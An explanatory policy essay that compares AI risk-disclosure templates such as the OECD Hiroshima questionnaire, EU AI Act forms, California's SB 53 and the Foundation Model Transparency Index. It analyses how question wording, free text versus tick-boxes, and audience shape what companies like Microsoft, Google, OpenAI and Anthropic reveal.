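# How the design of disclosure templates shapes what AI companies reveal about risk

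## What is a disclosure template, and which ones do AI companies fill in?

A disclosure template is a questionnaire, form or list of required contents that tells a company what to report and in what format. Tax authorities and stock exchanges have long used such templates, but they are new to AI companies. In 2023 a group of university researchers began scoring AI developers against a fixed list of 100 items. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire on AI risk. Later that year new European Union rules took effect and California passed a law, making some reporting a legal duty. Most of what companies do about AI risk is still voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 to manage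 the risks of their most capable models, and found that only a few jurisdictions were starting to write such practices into law.

The wording and layout of a template affect what readers learn, even when every company answers truthfully. For example, an invented company called Northgate is about to release a chatbot. It hired five outside specialists to attack the chatbot for ten days, and they found 14 ways around its safeguards. Northgate's engineers closed 11 of them and left three open. Because of what the specialists found, the company also held back a feature that would have let the chatbot send email.

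One form has a single question: "Do you test your AI systems for risks before release? Please describe your approach." Northgate's staff write that the company tests all its systems rigorously, works with leading outside experts and improves its safeguards continuously. Another form has boxes for the number of outside testers (the staff enter 5), the days of testing (10), the faults found (14) and the faults still open on release day (3). Both answers are true, but readers of the first can't tell that the testers found any faults. The second answer discloses the three open faults but leaves out the email feature, because the form has no box for it.

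Northgate's paragraph is free text, which the company words itself at whatever length and level of detail it chooses. The boxes are structured fields, which limit an answer to a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. The paragraph is also boilerplate, text that another company could print unchanged. The numbers have more specificity, meaning they give particular facts. But free text doesn't have to be boilerplate, and Northgate could have used its paragraph to explain the decision about email.

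### The templates in use

The Hiroshima framework has the widest reach. In 2023 the G7, seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 they asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies apply it. The OECD wrote a questionnaire, piloted it that year, launched it in 2025 and released a simplified version in May 2026. Developers can fill it in, and so can companies that only use or supply advanced AI, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The 2025 version had 39 questions in seven sections, which run from risk identification to research spending, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The OECD publishes the answers. It received 25 reports in 2025, and *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) drew on 31 that companies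 filed under the simplified version between June and September 2026.

The European Union has two templates, both for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. The *Model Documentation Form* is part of a code of practice that independent experts drafted and companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, requires signatories to record everything the form covers but lets them use a different layout. The form is meant for the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for these models), national regulators and "downstream providers", the businesses that build products on someone else's model. Most of it covers how the company built the model: its design, training data, computing power and energy use. For models that pose the gravest risks,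 signatories describe those risks in a separate Safety and Security Model Report, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises.

The other EU template is for a public summary of training content, meaning the text, images and other data a model learned from. The European Commission wrote the template, and every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must use it to publish a summary, even if the company gives the model away under an open licence. The Commission's *General FAQ* names copyright holders as a main audience, since they need to find out whether a company trained a model on their work.

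California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature listed what the disclosures must contain and left the layout to the companies. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The large developers must also publish a company-wide framework for managing catastrophic risk and send confidential summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, a developer can meet the transparency-report requirement by putting the required information in a model card or system card.

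Model cards and system cards are documents that companies publish with an AI model or product to describe its uses, tests, risks and limits. Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard sheet. Companies now decide what each card includes and how long it is, and their readers range from software developers to journalists. Because the documents vary so much, one project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has turned them into a set of trading cards so that people can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

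Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Transparency Index). They score AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure and publish the results for policymakers, journalists, customers and investors. Participation is voluntary, but a company that declines may be scored anyway. For the 2025 index, the researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

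A large developer deals with several of these templates at once. OpenAI, for example, publishes system cards, filed a report with the Index in 2025, and pledged in 2026 to complete the new Hiroshima questionnaire. The templates also overlap in subject matter. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, mapped the new Hiroshima questions onto the EU's rules. Ségerie and Salter (2026) report in *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions dealt with topics the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those aligned strongly or partially with the rules. Northgate's situation, in which one set of facts goes into two different forms, is therefore ordinary for real companies.

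### What disclosure is meant to achieve

The organizations behind these templates have different goals for them. The OECD (2026) presents the Hiroshima reports as comparable information that builds trust and helps good practices spread. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that voluntary reporting had been too inconsistent to protect the public. The Commission wants people with legal rights over data to be able to exercise those rights. Wan and colleagues hope that outsiders who can compare companies will press them to disclose more.

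Each of these aims implies a reader with different needs. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know each model's limits and test results. A regulator may need trade secrets. An investor wants to know what could go wrong and what it would cost the company, while a citizen or journalist may want to know how the public could be harmed.

Disclosure can also change a company internally, even if no outsider reads the report. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the Hiroshima questionnaire can help an organisation settle who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* also describes internal benefits that participants reported to the OECD. This evidence comes largely from companies that volunteered and then spoke well of the exercise, so it doesn't reliably show whether they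 managed risk better afterwards.

A form can serve one of these aims and fail another. The open questions of the first Hiroshima version let very different organisations take part, from telecoms operators to firms with fewer than ten staff. Bogen and colleagues conclude that the same openness greatly reduced the reports' comparability, the degree to which a reader can compare two companies' answers, or one company's answers in two different years. That is tolerable if the purpose is self-examination, but a serious defect if the purpose is to help a customer choose a supplier. The EU's documentation form can give a regulator precise figures without the public seeing any of them, because the code only encourages companies to publish.

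### The choices behind a form

Whoever writes a template has to choose the unit of reporting, which can be one model, one product or the whole company. A company-wide report can describe a safety committee in detail but leave out the model the company released last week. A report on one model can list its test results without revealing who had the power to stop the release. California's legislators dealt with this by requiring both kinds of document.

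The wording of a template also affects how much a company reveals. A company can answer "Do you have a policy on licensed data?" with just "yes". The matching indicator in the Transparency Index requires the company to name its top five sources of licensed data by volume.

A template may use free text, structured fields or both. The *Model Documentation Form* has tick-boxes for the kinds of input a model accepts, a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and free text for most of the rest. Its drafters suggested 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the design of the training process. Wan and colleagues give much more detailed guidance, with notes on what would satisfy each indicator and an example of a good disclosure for each. The first Hiroshima questionnaire had no page limit, and companies could decide how much detail to give.

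The audience affects how exact an answer can be. In the EU form, the AI Office can obtain a model's number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) to two significant figures, while national regulators and downstream businesses get one of eight size ranges.

Of these templates, only the Index produces a score from a company's completed answers. Most of the templates involve little checking of those answers. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then confirm that the company is eligible, that it answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. None of the templates requires assurance, in which an independent party examines a report and states an opinion on its accuracy.

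| Template | Voluntary or required | Unit of reporting | Answer format | Audience | Scoring and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Voluntary | Mostly the whole company | Free text in 2025; tick-boxes and free text since 2026 | Public | No score; OECD checks completeness only |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Optional layout for required information | One model | Tick-boxes, numbers, free text with suggested lengths | AI Office, national regulators, downstream businesses | No score; AI Office can request it |
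| EU summary of training content | Required | One model, or several with identical summaries | Set sections with both fixed and descriptive answers | Public, especially rights holders | No score; AI Office can impose fines |
| SB 53 transparency report | Required | One model | List of contents, layout left to the company | Public | No score; materially false statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful |
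| Model card or system card | Voluntary, but can serve as the SB 53 report | One model or product | Company decides | Public | None built in |
| Transparency Index | Voluntary | A flagship model and the company behind it | 100 indicators, each with a written disclosure | Public | Score out of 100; researchers judge each disclosure |

These choices limit one another. Researchers can't score free text consistently until they have decided what counts as an answer, so scored templates tend to have narrow questions. A company will presumably give exact figures more readily to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality than to its competitors, so the designers of a form with a wider audience may have to accept vaguer answers.

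### Why sustainability reporting is the natural comparison

A few dozen Hiroshima reports and 13 scored companies are too few to show which of these choices matter most. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting offers far more evidence. Companies have produced ESG reports for decades, at first by choice and later, in many countries, because the law required it. Researchers have thousands of these reports to study and can compare a company's reports from before and after a rule changed. ESG reporting is also similar to AI disclosure because a company describes its own conduct, including harm it may do to others, to readers who can't see inside the company and whom it would like to impress.

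Six standards dominate that literature:

- GRI, the Global Reporting Initiative, publishes voluntary standards for reporting a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people to a broad public.
- SASB, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, wrote a separate set of measures for each industry, limited to matters likely to affect a company's finances.
- TCFD, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, issued recommendations in 2017 on how companies should report climate risk to investors, and disbanded in 2023.
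- CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies a yearly environmental questionnaire on behalf of investors and large customers, and grades the answers.
- ISSB, the International Sustainability Standards Board, took over the work of SASB and TCFD and issued its first global standards for investors in 2023; each government decides whether to make them compulsory.
- ESRS, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, are the EU's legally binding set, and cover both a company's effects on the world and the world's effects on the company.

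Several of these templates have rough counterparts in AI. CDP combines a questionnaire like the OECD's with grading like the Index's. The ESRS, like the EU's AI templates, are part of a legal regime.

The comparison with ESG reporting has limits. Companies can report greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes, using methods that most of them share, but there is no such unit for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. An AI company may also release several models between annual reports, while a cement plant changes slowly. Evidence about particular measurements in ESG reporting therefore probably carries over to AI less well than evidence about how companies handle vague questions, unflattering facts and outside checks.

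## How does the wording of a question change the answer?

The first Hiroshima questionnaire offers the best evidence on how AI companies handle vague questions. Two groups of researchers have studied the answers, nearly all in free text, that two dozen organisations gave in 2025. Every organisation saw the same wording, so neither group could compare different versions of a question. Their conclusions about why organisations answered as they did rest on a close reading of the answers and on interviews.

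Bogen and colleagues, most of them from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society groups and staff at large AI companies. The survey is the weakest source, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not its details. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study nonetheless criticises the way large developers answered.

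The reports differ in length, scope, perspective and format. They range from 9 to 60 pages, with a median between 17 and 18, based on the page counts that Bogen and colleagues list. Thirteen organisations described the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems. The other ten mixed the two or took some other approach. About a third used links heavily, and about a third answered some questions by referring to their own earlier answers.

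Even the long reports contain few facts that an outsider could check. Organisations described their red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, but they rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also failed to separate practices already in place from pilots and plans. In Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, one passage begins "Looking ahead, we are integrating more advanced adversarial techniques", so a reader can't tell whether that work had started.

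Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this vagueness to the wording of the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to reply in general terms that they did. On privacy, companies reported that they had policies but gave little detail on how they hide personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed. Answers about who is responsible for managing risk were even less detailed. But the privacy example doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because the main privacy question on the form begins with "How", which allows a detailed answer but doesn't require one.

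The people who wrote the reports had trouble with the questions too. In April and May 2025, three researchers in Japan interviewed staff from 11 of the 19 organisations then taking part, seven Japanese and four American. Most had drafted their company's answers. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) reports that many interviewees found the intent of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to include. Some weren't sure whether to describe one model or the whole company.

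The form didn't specify an audience, so the companies also wrote for different readers. Ema and colleagues identified five audiences: international bodies, governments, business customers and technical partners, the general public, and the company's own staff. A company that wanted to reassure customers wrote for engineers and compliance officers, while one that wanted public trust explained abstract ideas with familiar examples.

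Some interviewees defended the vague phrase "advanced AI systems" because it let companies report on small language models and AI agents, which a strict definition might have excluded. Ema and colleagues partly agreed, and wanted to keep one questionnaire for everyone and have each company state its audience at the top. Bogen and colleagues instead recommended different guidance and questions for developers and deployers. The interviewees' argument is a good reason to define eligibility loosely, but it doesn't justify questions with an unclear purpose, which don't help small companies any more than large ones.

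### Five faults in the 2025 questions

The 2025 form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has several faults that survey designers learn to avoid. The most common is the yes-or-no opening. Eighteen of the 39 questions begin this way, and seven of those include no request for an explanation or an example. Question 1d, on whether an organisation uses incident reports, "including reports shared by other organizations", to help identify risks, is the extreme case because the form accepts only a yes or a no. Microsoft, Anthropic (2025), Google (2025) and OpenAI (2025) all answered "yes", in reports that share the same title. A company could truthfully give that answer whether its staff study every published incident or once read about one.

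Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes experiments in which randomly chosen groups answered different versions of a question. In one experiment, most people in one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions were, while most people in another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. At least some of them would probably have agreed with either statement.

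Jon Krosnick offered an explanation for why wording matters in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). To answer a question well, a person has to work out what it means, search their memory, form a judgment and put it into words. Some people instead settle for the first answer that seems adequate, which Krosnick called satisficing, a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon. He expected more of it when questions are difficult and respondents are less able or less motivated.

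This research studied individuals, mostly members of the public giving their opinions, not legal departments. Companies may also try to save effort when they answer. Several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating their departments was hard, and some answered mainly by rearranging information they had already published. But a lawyer who shortens an answer may instead want to avoid a statement that a customer or a court could later hold against the company. A clearer question won't persuade someone who prefers to be vague, though it helps people who are trying to save effort.

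Companies do not agree with everything they are asked. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications analysed the first-round reports for *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a Japanese-language guide to taking part, and found that some organisations used no outside experts. The OECD could reverse some questions to test whether companies agree by default. For instance, it could ask whether a company had released any model without outside testing. The 2025 form has no question like that.

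Another problem is combining two or more questions into one. Question 1e asks whether the company uses risk metrics and with what caveats, whether many kinds of people can report faults to it, and whether it rewards those who do. A company can answer "yes" to 1g if it helps develop international standards or best practices, or merely uses them, so readers can't tell from the answer which of these it does.

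The form also doesn't define its scope. In question 1c, the OECD asked how companies test "the model's/system's fitness for moving beyond the development stage", without specifying which model. Microsoft answered with its general procedure. OpenAI described its process and gave GPT-4o, released 11 months earlier, as an example. The case that wording affected the answers is strongest here, because companies told the OECD that they hadn't known whether to report on the organisation or on particular systems.

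Some key terms also lack definitions. Question 1a mentions "unreasonable risks" without explaining what makes a risk unreasonable. The OECD does define "advanced AI systems", but according to Bogen and colleagues the definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, which would include a spam filter. Even so, TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services company, marked several sections "not applicable", saying it didn't deploy advanced AI. Ema and colleagues found that companies used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" to mean different things. Participants asked for a shared glossary, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

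Finally, some questions contain qualifiers. In question 3d, the OECD asked whether companies provide information about the sources of their training data "as appropriate". In question 5a, it asked what mechanisms, "if any", tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, "where possible and appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate, so a reader can't tell whether an omission is justified or just convenient. Deleting these phrases from the form would help only a little, because companies add their own. Question 1f has no such qualifier, but Google's answer includes "where appropriate" and Microsoft's includes "as appropriate".

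### Four companies answer question 1f

In question 1f, the OECD asked whether companies use "external independent expertise" to identify and evaluate risks "and if yes, how". It then asked whether they have ways to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties.

Microsoft replied with four paragraphs. It wrote that evaluations before the release of its most capable models "involve qualified and expert external actors that meet relevant security standards", but didn't name any of them. Google began with "Yes" and described how outside groups had tested its Gemini 1.5 model, also without naming them. OpenAI wrote "Yes" and referred readers to its answer to 1c, which named several testers, including the AI evaluation organisations METR and Apollo. Anthropic gave only two pointers to its website, the first beginning "For information about external evaluations, please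 see".

The second part of the question got weaker answers because it shared a box with the first. Microsoft answered it in one sentence at the end, naming an online portal for researchers. Google described a $10 million research fund and an agreement among AI developers to share information about threats, but no way for an outsider to report a fault, although it had described its reward programme for people who find vulnerabilities under 1e. OpenAI referred to 1c, where it briefly mentions its own reward programme, and its feedback form for users also appears under 1e. Both Google and OpenAI had reporting channels, and would probably have described them here if this part had been a separate question.

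Bogen and colleagues sorted organisations by how they used links. Some linked to further detail, some linked instead of answering, and some wrote nearly everything in the report itself. Larger companies with many published documents tended to link more. A link doesn't always mean less information. Anthropic's answer links to its *Voluntary Commitments* web page, which lists METR and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, more than Microsoft disclosed in four paragraphs.

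If a company answers a question with a link, the linked page can later change. Anthropic filed its report in April 2025, but the page it linked to now refers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the American government adopted that June. Anthropic must have edited the page after filing, so a reader who follows the link can't be sure what the answer was in April. For this reason, Bogen and colleagues want companies to answer within the form, even if that means pasting in text from elsewhere.

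### What the companies chose for themselves

Anthropic's report has 10 pages and Microsoft's has 60. Both companies had the same questions, so wording can't explain the difference. Anthropic sent readers to another page in 36 of its 39 answers. One exception was its answer to 4b, a question that opens with a yes-or-no part on whether relevant staff receive training, followed by how. Anthropic gave a specific answer, saying that all staff read and acknowledge its security and privacy policies when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about its policy on dangerous capabilities during induction.

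Microsoft's long answers weren't always specific. Its answer to 1a, on how it classifies risks, starts with several paragraphs about its commitment to transparency and the promise of AI. But further down, it lists three capabilities that trigger extra review: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone.

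A company's size doesn't account for length either. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten staff, wrote 22 pages. All nine Japanese reports run 10 to 18 pages, while five of the seven American ones have more than 20, which suggests that national habits or advice within Japan played a part. Bogen and colleagues noticed that, among developers of the largest models, the companies under the most public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and instead direct readers to documents they control. Some small firms mixed facts with promotion. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of a similar form that AI vendors complete for public agencies, sorts the vendors' answers using labels such as "positive sales language" and "references to trust or fairness without evidence". Researchers could use the same labels to measure how much of a Hiroshima report is advertising.

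A company can choose to give more detail than a narrow question requires. In its report, Google answered "yes" to 1d, then used an optional comments box at the end of the section to explain how it collects user feedback and shares information about threats with other developers.

The wording of the questions seems to explain why companies described different things, skipped the second half of a question or gave identical one-word answers. Companies mostly chose for themselves how much to write, whether to name their testers and whether to answer with a link. But the two causes overlap, because companies helped to write the questions. Ema and colleagues list 17 organisations that contributed to the form, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If these companies preferred questions that were easy to answer vaguely, some of the vague wording was also their choice, but there is no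 public evidence on whether they did.

### Rewriting question 1f

A better version of 1f would name the facts it wants, so that a vague answer leaves an obvious gap. It would also cover one model and split the two parts. The first part could read:

*Name the most capable model you released in the past 12 months, and answer for that model.*

1. *List each person or organisation outside your company who tested it for risks before release. If there were none, write "none". If you can't name a tester, write "withheld" and give the reason.*
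2. *For each tester, state which risk they tested for, how many days they had, which version of the model they used and who paid them.*
3. *Describe the most serious problem they found, what you changed because of it, and what remained unfixed on release day.*

The second part would become a separate question: *Where can someone outside your company report a risk or fault? How many reports did you receive in the past 12 months, and how many led to a change?*

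The table below compares the four companies' 2025 answers with some of these requests. OpenAI's row includes its answer to 1c because OpenAI referred readers to it.

| Company | Testers named | Model | Testing time | Problems found | Channel for outside reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Link only | Link only | Link only | Link only | Link only |
| Google | None | Gemini 1.5 | Full-time for some groups, one or two days a week for others | None | None given |
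| Microsoft | None | None | None | None | Researcher portal |
| OpenAI | METR, Apollo, US and UK AI Safety Institutes | GPT-4o and o1 | Several months for GPT-4o | Links to system cards | Reward programme for finding faults |

All four answers look complete under the original wording, but under the new wording Microsoft's four paragraphs would leave most of the first part blank. Northgate, the invented company, would have to report its testers, their time and the faults they found, and would have a place to explain why it held back the email feature.

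The new version has drawbacks. Describing an unfixed fault in public could help attackers, so a company might need to withhold details for a time. Some testers work under confidentiality agreements. A deployer that only uses other companies' models would have little to write, which would bother the interviewees who valued a form open to everyone. The company also decides which problem was the "most serious", and the OECD doesn't check. A company could still mislead readers, but it would have to make a false or incomplete statement of fact, because a general statement would no longer be enough.

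Bogen and colleagues suggested their own follow-up questions. One is whether a report explains the company's process for ranking risks rather than "just claiming it exists". A company would find that hard to satisfy with boilerplate. Others, such as whether the report discusses board oversight, repeat the original fault because a company could satisfy them with one general sentence.

Careful wording also can't make up for a missing question. None of the 39 questions requires a company to list the risks that its own systems pose. *Unmitigated?* (2026), an analysis of the safeguards that large companies report, found that the OECD's 2026 revision still doesn't require this list or ask which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming a single risk. That is why the rewritten 1f includes the risk that each tester examined.

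### Guidance and model answers

Advice on how to answer is an easier remedy than new questions, and Japan has produced the most of it. For each question in the 2025 form, the ministry's guide explains the intent, describes how first-round organisations approached it and lists what an answer might include. For 1f, it explains that outside experts should be independent enough to reduce bias and oversights in the company's own judgment, a purpose not stated in the question. It also explains that both 1e and 1f cover channels for reporting faults, but 1e concerns people inside and outside the company, while 1f is specifically about third parties. A company that had read this in 2025 would have been less likely to skip the second part.

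The ministry published the guide in June 2026, just after the OECD revised the form, and warned readers that some questions had changed. The guide covers the original wording, so companies using the new form have to work out which advice still applies.

The Tokyo interviewers had already produced a handbook, *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). In it, they advise companies to state at the start who the report is for and whether it covers a model, a service or the whole organisation. They also advise companies to label each practice "Implemented", "In Progress" or "Not Yet Implemented", and to summarise the main points of any document they link to. This advice addresses most of the faults that Bogen and colleagues found. But it is optional, and if a company leaves out a label, nothing in its report will show readers that the label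 is missing.

The handbook comes with a worksheet that gives two sample answers for each question, one common and one more detailed. Ema and colleagues wrote these by summarising and generalising reports from April 2025, and tell companies to adapt them to their own situation. The ministry also built its lists from first-round reports. In both cases, the examples come from the reports whose vagueness prompted the demand for guidance. A company reporting for the first time may use them to repeat what others usually say, which would make the reports more alike but no more informative.

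Companies can copy a general sample answer more easily than a specific one. For 1f, the ministry suggests mentioning academic institutions, government agencies, certification bodies and industry groups, or setting up an advisory committee. Almost any large company could adapt that list into a respectable paragraph. A sample built on exact figures like Northgate's would be much harder to reuse, since another company would have to replace every number or report false ones. Bogen and colleagues also recommend short worked examples of good reporting, and examples with exact figures would carry less risk of being copied than general ones.

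Generative AI makes copying even easier. KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, told Ema and colleagues that it had given the 2025 questions to an AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the drafts. KDDI thought this was efficient and helped it avoid revealing confidential information. Such a draft can gather scattered facts in one place, but it can't disclose anything that isn't already public.

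## What is gained and lost when tick-boxes and fixed fields replace free text?

In May 2026 the OECD replaced most of the open questions in the Hiroshima framework with tick-boxes, tables and yes-or-no choices. OECD analysts had found that the 2025 reports varied widely, and Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed this partly to the form's lack of structure. The 2024 pilot had also contained yes-or-no questions and a few lists. The three versions cover the same subjects in different formats, so readers can compare what each lets a company leave out.

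### From the pilot to version 2.0

Twenty organisations from ten countries piloted the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The form went through the code's 11 actions one at a time. Many questions required a yes or a no and then left space to elaborate. Each part ended with a box for comments on how clear the questions were and how long they took to answer. The OECD collected the answers to improve the form rather than to inform the public.

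After the pilot, the OECD set out to streamline the text, and seems to have done so partly by combining questions. For example, question 1e of the 2025 form combines subjects that had separate questions in the pilot. Some of the double questions that caused trouble in 2025 therefore probably came from an effort to save companies time.

The new form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has 31 main questions. A company first ticks its role: model developer, application developer (which builds products on a model), deployer or other. Each question is labelled with the roles it suits. For example, the question on sources of training data is for model developers, and the one on telling users they are dealing with AI is for application developers and deployers. The labels are only recommendations, so a company in another role may answer too.

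Thirteen of the 31 questions are lists on which a company ticks everything that applies. Another 14 allow a single choice, and "no" is one of the options. The other four are tables, free text or groups of lists. Many questions also have a free-text follow-up, and the OECD has made much of this text compulsory.

The new structure fixes one of the faults in the 2025 form by including a separate question about how outsiders can report a problem. Question 3 offers five answers: the company both receives and shares reports, only receives them, only shares them, does neither, or finds the question not applicable. A company that says it receives reports then fills in a table of who can submit them, and must either explain how to do so or give a link.

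### Rewards for finding faults, in three formats

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find faults in their products and report them privately. All three versions of the Hiroshima form cover these rewards, with different results.

In the pilot, companies had to answer yes or no to question F6, on whether they had "incentive programs for the responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities". Those that answered yes could elaborate in question F7, but the OECD didn't mark it as compulsory. Companies therefore had to say if they had no programme, but one with a token programme could answer "yes" without describing it.

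In 2025 the subject came last in the three-part question 1e. OpenAI answered fully, naming its bug bounty and the firm that runs it, linking to its vulnerability reporting policy, and describing a grant programme for cybersecurity research. Anthropic referred readers to a section of its website. If a company with no programme had written only about its risk metrics, readers couldn't have told whether it had nothing to report or had overlooked the last part.

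In version 2.0, question 4 lists seven kinds of incentive, including paid rewards, public recognition, early access to products, and research grants. A company can also tick "other" or "not applicable". The follow-up, 4.A, requires links, details, or the words "Not applicable". This improves on both earlier versions because readers can now count how many companies offer each kind of incentive and follow any links to check.

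The list can also bring out facts that a free-text answer omitted. One option is a disclosure programme with "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against people who report faults in good faith. In its 2025 answer, OpenAI mentioned a disclosure policy but did not say whether it included this promise. Someone at the company would have to check that before they could truthfully tick the box.

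But other options are so broad that almost any company could tick them. One is "Internal incentives and culture", which would cover a manager thanking staff for pointing out problems. Another combines research grants with contracts and the hiring of red teamers. Northgate, the invented company that hired five specialists to attack its chatbot, could tick that box even if it has never rewarded anyone who reported a fault uninvited.

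The new list also has no option for "no". A company that builds powerful models but has no reward programme has to choose "not applicable", the same answer as a small firm that uses someone else's chatbot and has no reason to run one. The pilot's yes-or-no question was better on this point.

| Version | What the company fills in | What a reader can learn | What a company that does very little could truthfully answer |
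|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | A yes or a no, with optional details | Whether the company says it has a programme (OECD staff only) | "No", or "yes" with no details if it has a token programme |
| 2025 form | Free text, in a box shared with two other questions | As much as the company chooses to write | An answer to the other two questions only |
| Version 2.0 | Ticks on a list, plus compulsory links or details | Which kinds of incentive the company says it offers, and where to read about them | A tick for internal culture, with a sentence about staff training |

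None of the three versions has a field for the facts that would show whether a programme works, such as which faults qualify, how much the company pays and how many reports it receives. These details matter in OpenAI's separate bug bounty for safety problems. According to SecurityWeek, a computer security news site, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe problem they can reproduce consistently, if they also recommend clear steps to fix it. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

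The range of faults that a programme covers matters even more. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors didn't discuss AI in connection with vulnerability disclosure. Another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most real incidents involved unsafe content. A company could therefore tick "paid rewards" if it pays for reports of flaws in its login page but not for reports that its chatbot will explain how to make a poison.

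### What a tick leaves out

Question 2 in version 2.0, on how companies identify and evaluate risks, has the longest list, with 17 practices, from internal red teaming to automated monitoring, and a box for others. A responsible company might do nearly all of them, so more ticks look better. The list could help a small firm by showing it what other companies do. But readers can't tell from a tick how often the company does something, how many of its systems it covers or what it found.

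For example, Northgate would tick independent third-party red teaming because it had five specialists working for ten days. A competitor that paid one consultant for an afternoon would tick the same box. Question 2 also covers both before and after release in a single list, so a company that tests its models only after release could give the same answer as one that tests them beforehand.

Some instructions make the boxes even easier to tick. In questions 8, on secure testing, and 10, on privacy, companies tick whatever applies to any AI technology they develop or deploy. Question 15.A, on what companies publish, covers documentation for "any of your AI products", so a company with ten products can tick the box for red-teaming results if it has published them for only one. It must add a link, but readers wouldn't notice what was missing unless they knew about the other nine products.

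The structured fields in Version 2.0 are almost entirely ticks and choices. None asks for the number of tests, faults or reports, so there is still no box for Northgate's 14 faults or the three that remained open on release day. The only amounts the OECD requests are a range for the number of employees and optional estimates of the staff time and money spent on compliance. Numbers would be harder to standardise, because companies count faults differently, but they would distinguish a thorough company from a careless one far better than another list of practices.

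Question 9.A has a different problem. Its list of safeguards that "promote lawful data use and transparency in AI training" mixes concrete measures, such as excluding data from websites known for large-scale piracy, with options that are closer to legal arguments. One describes cleaning data and splitting it into tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, as part of a "transformative" preparation process. Another describes training as a "non-consumptive use" of the data.

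American courts are more likely to allow use of a work without permission if the use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the work a new purpose or character. "Non-consumptive" usually means that a computer analyses a text without anyone reading it for its content. AI companies have used arguments like these to defend training on copyrighted works, and many authors and publishers reject them. A company that ticks a box calling its use transformative or non-consumptive is therefore taking a side in that dispute rather than reporting a safeguard that a reader could check. Nearly every developer of language models also splits text into tokens, so the tick wouldn't distinguish one developer from another. Two more options, not breaking the law on digital locks and consulting an intellectual property lawyer, set a similarly low standard.

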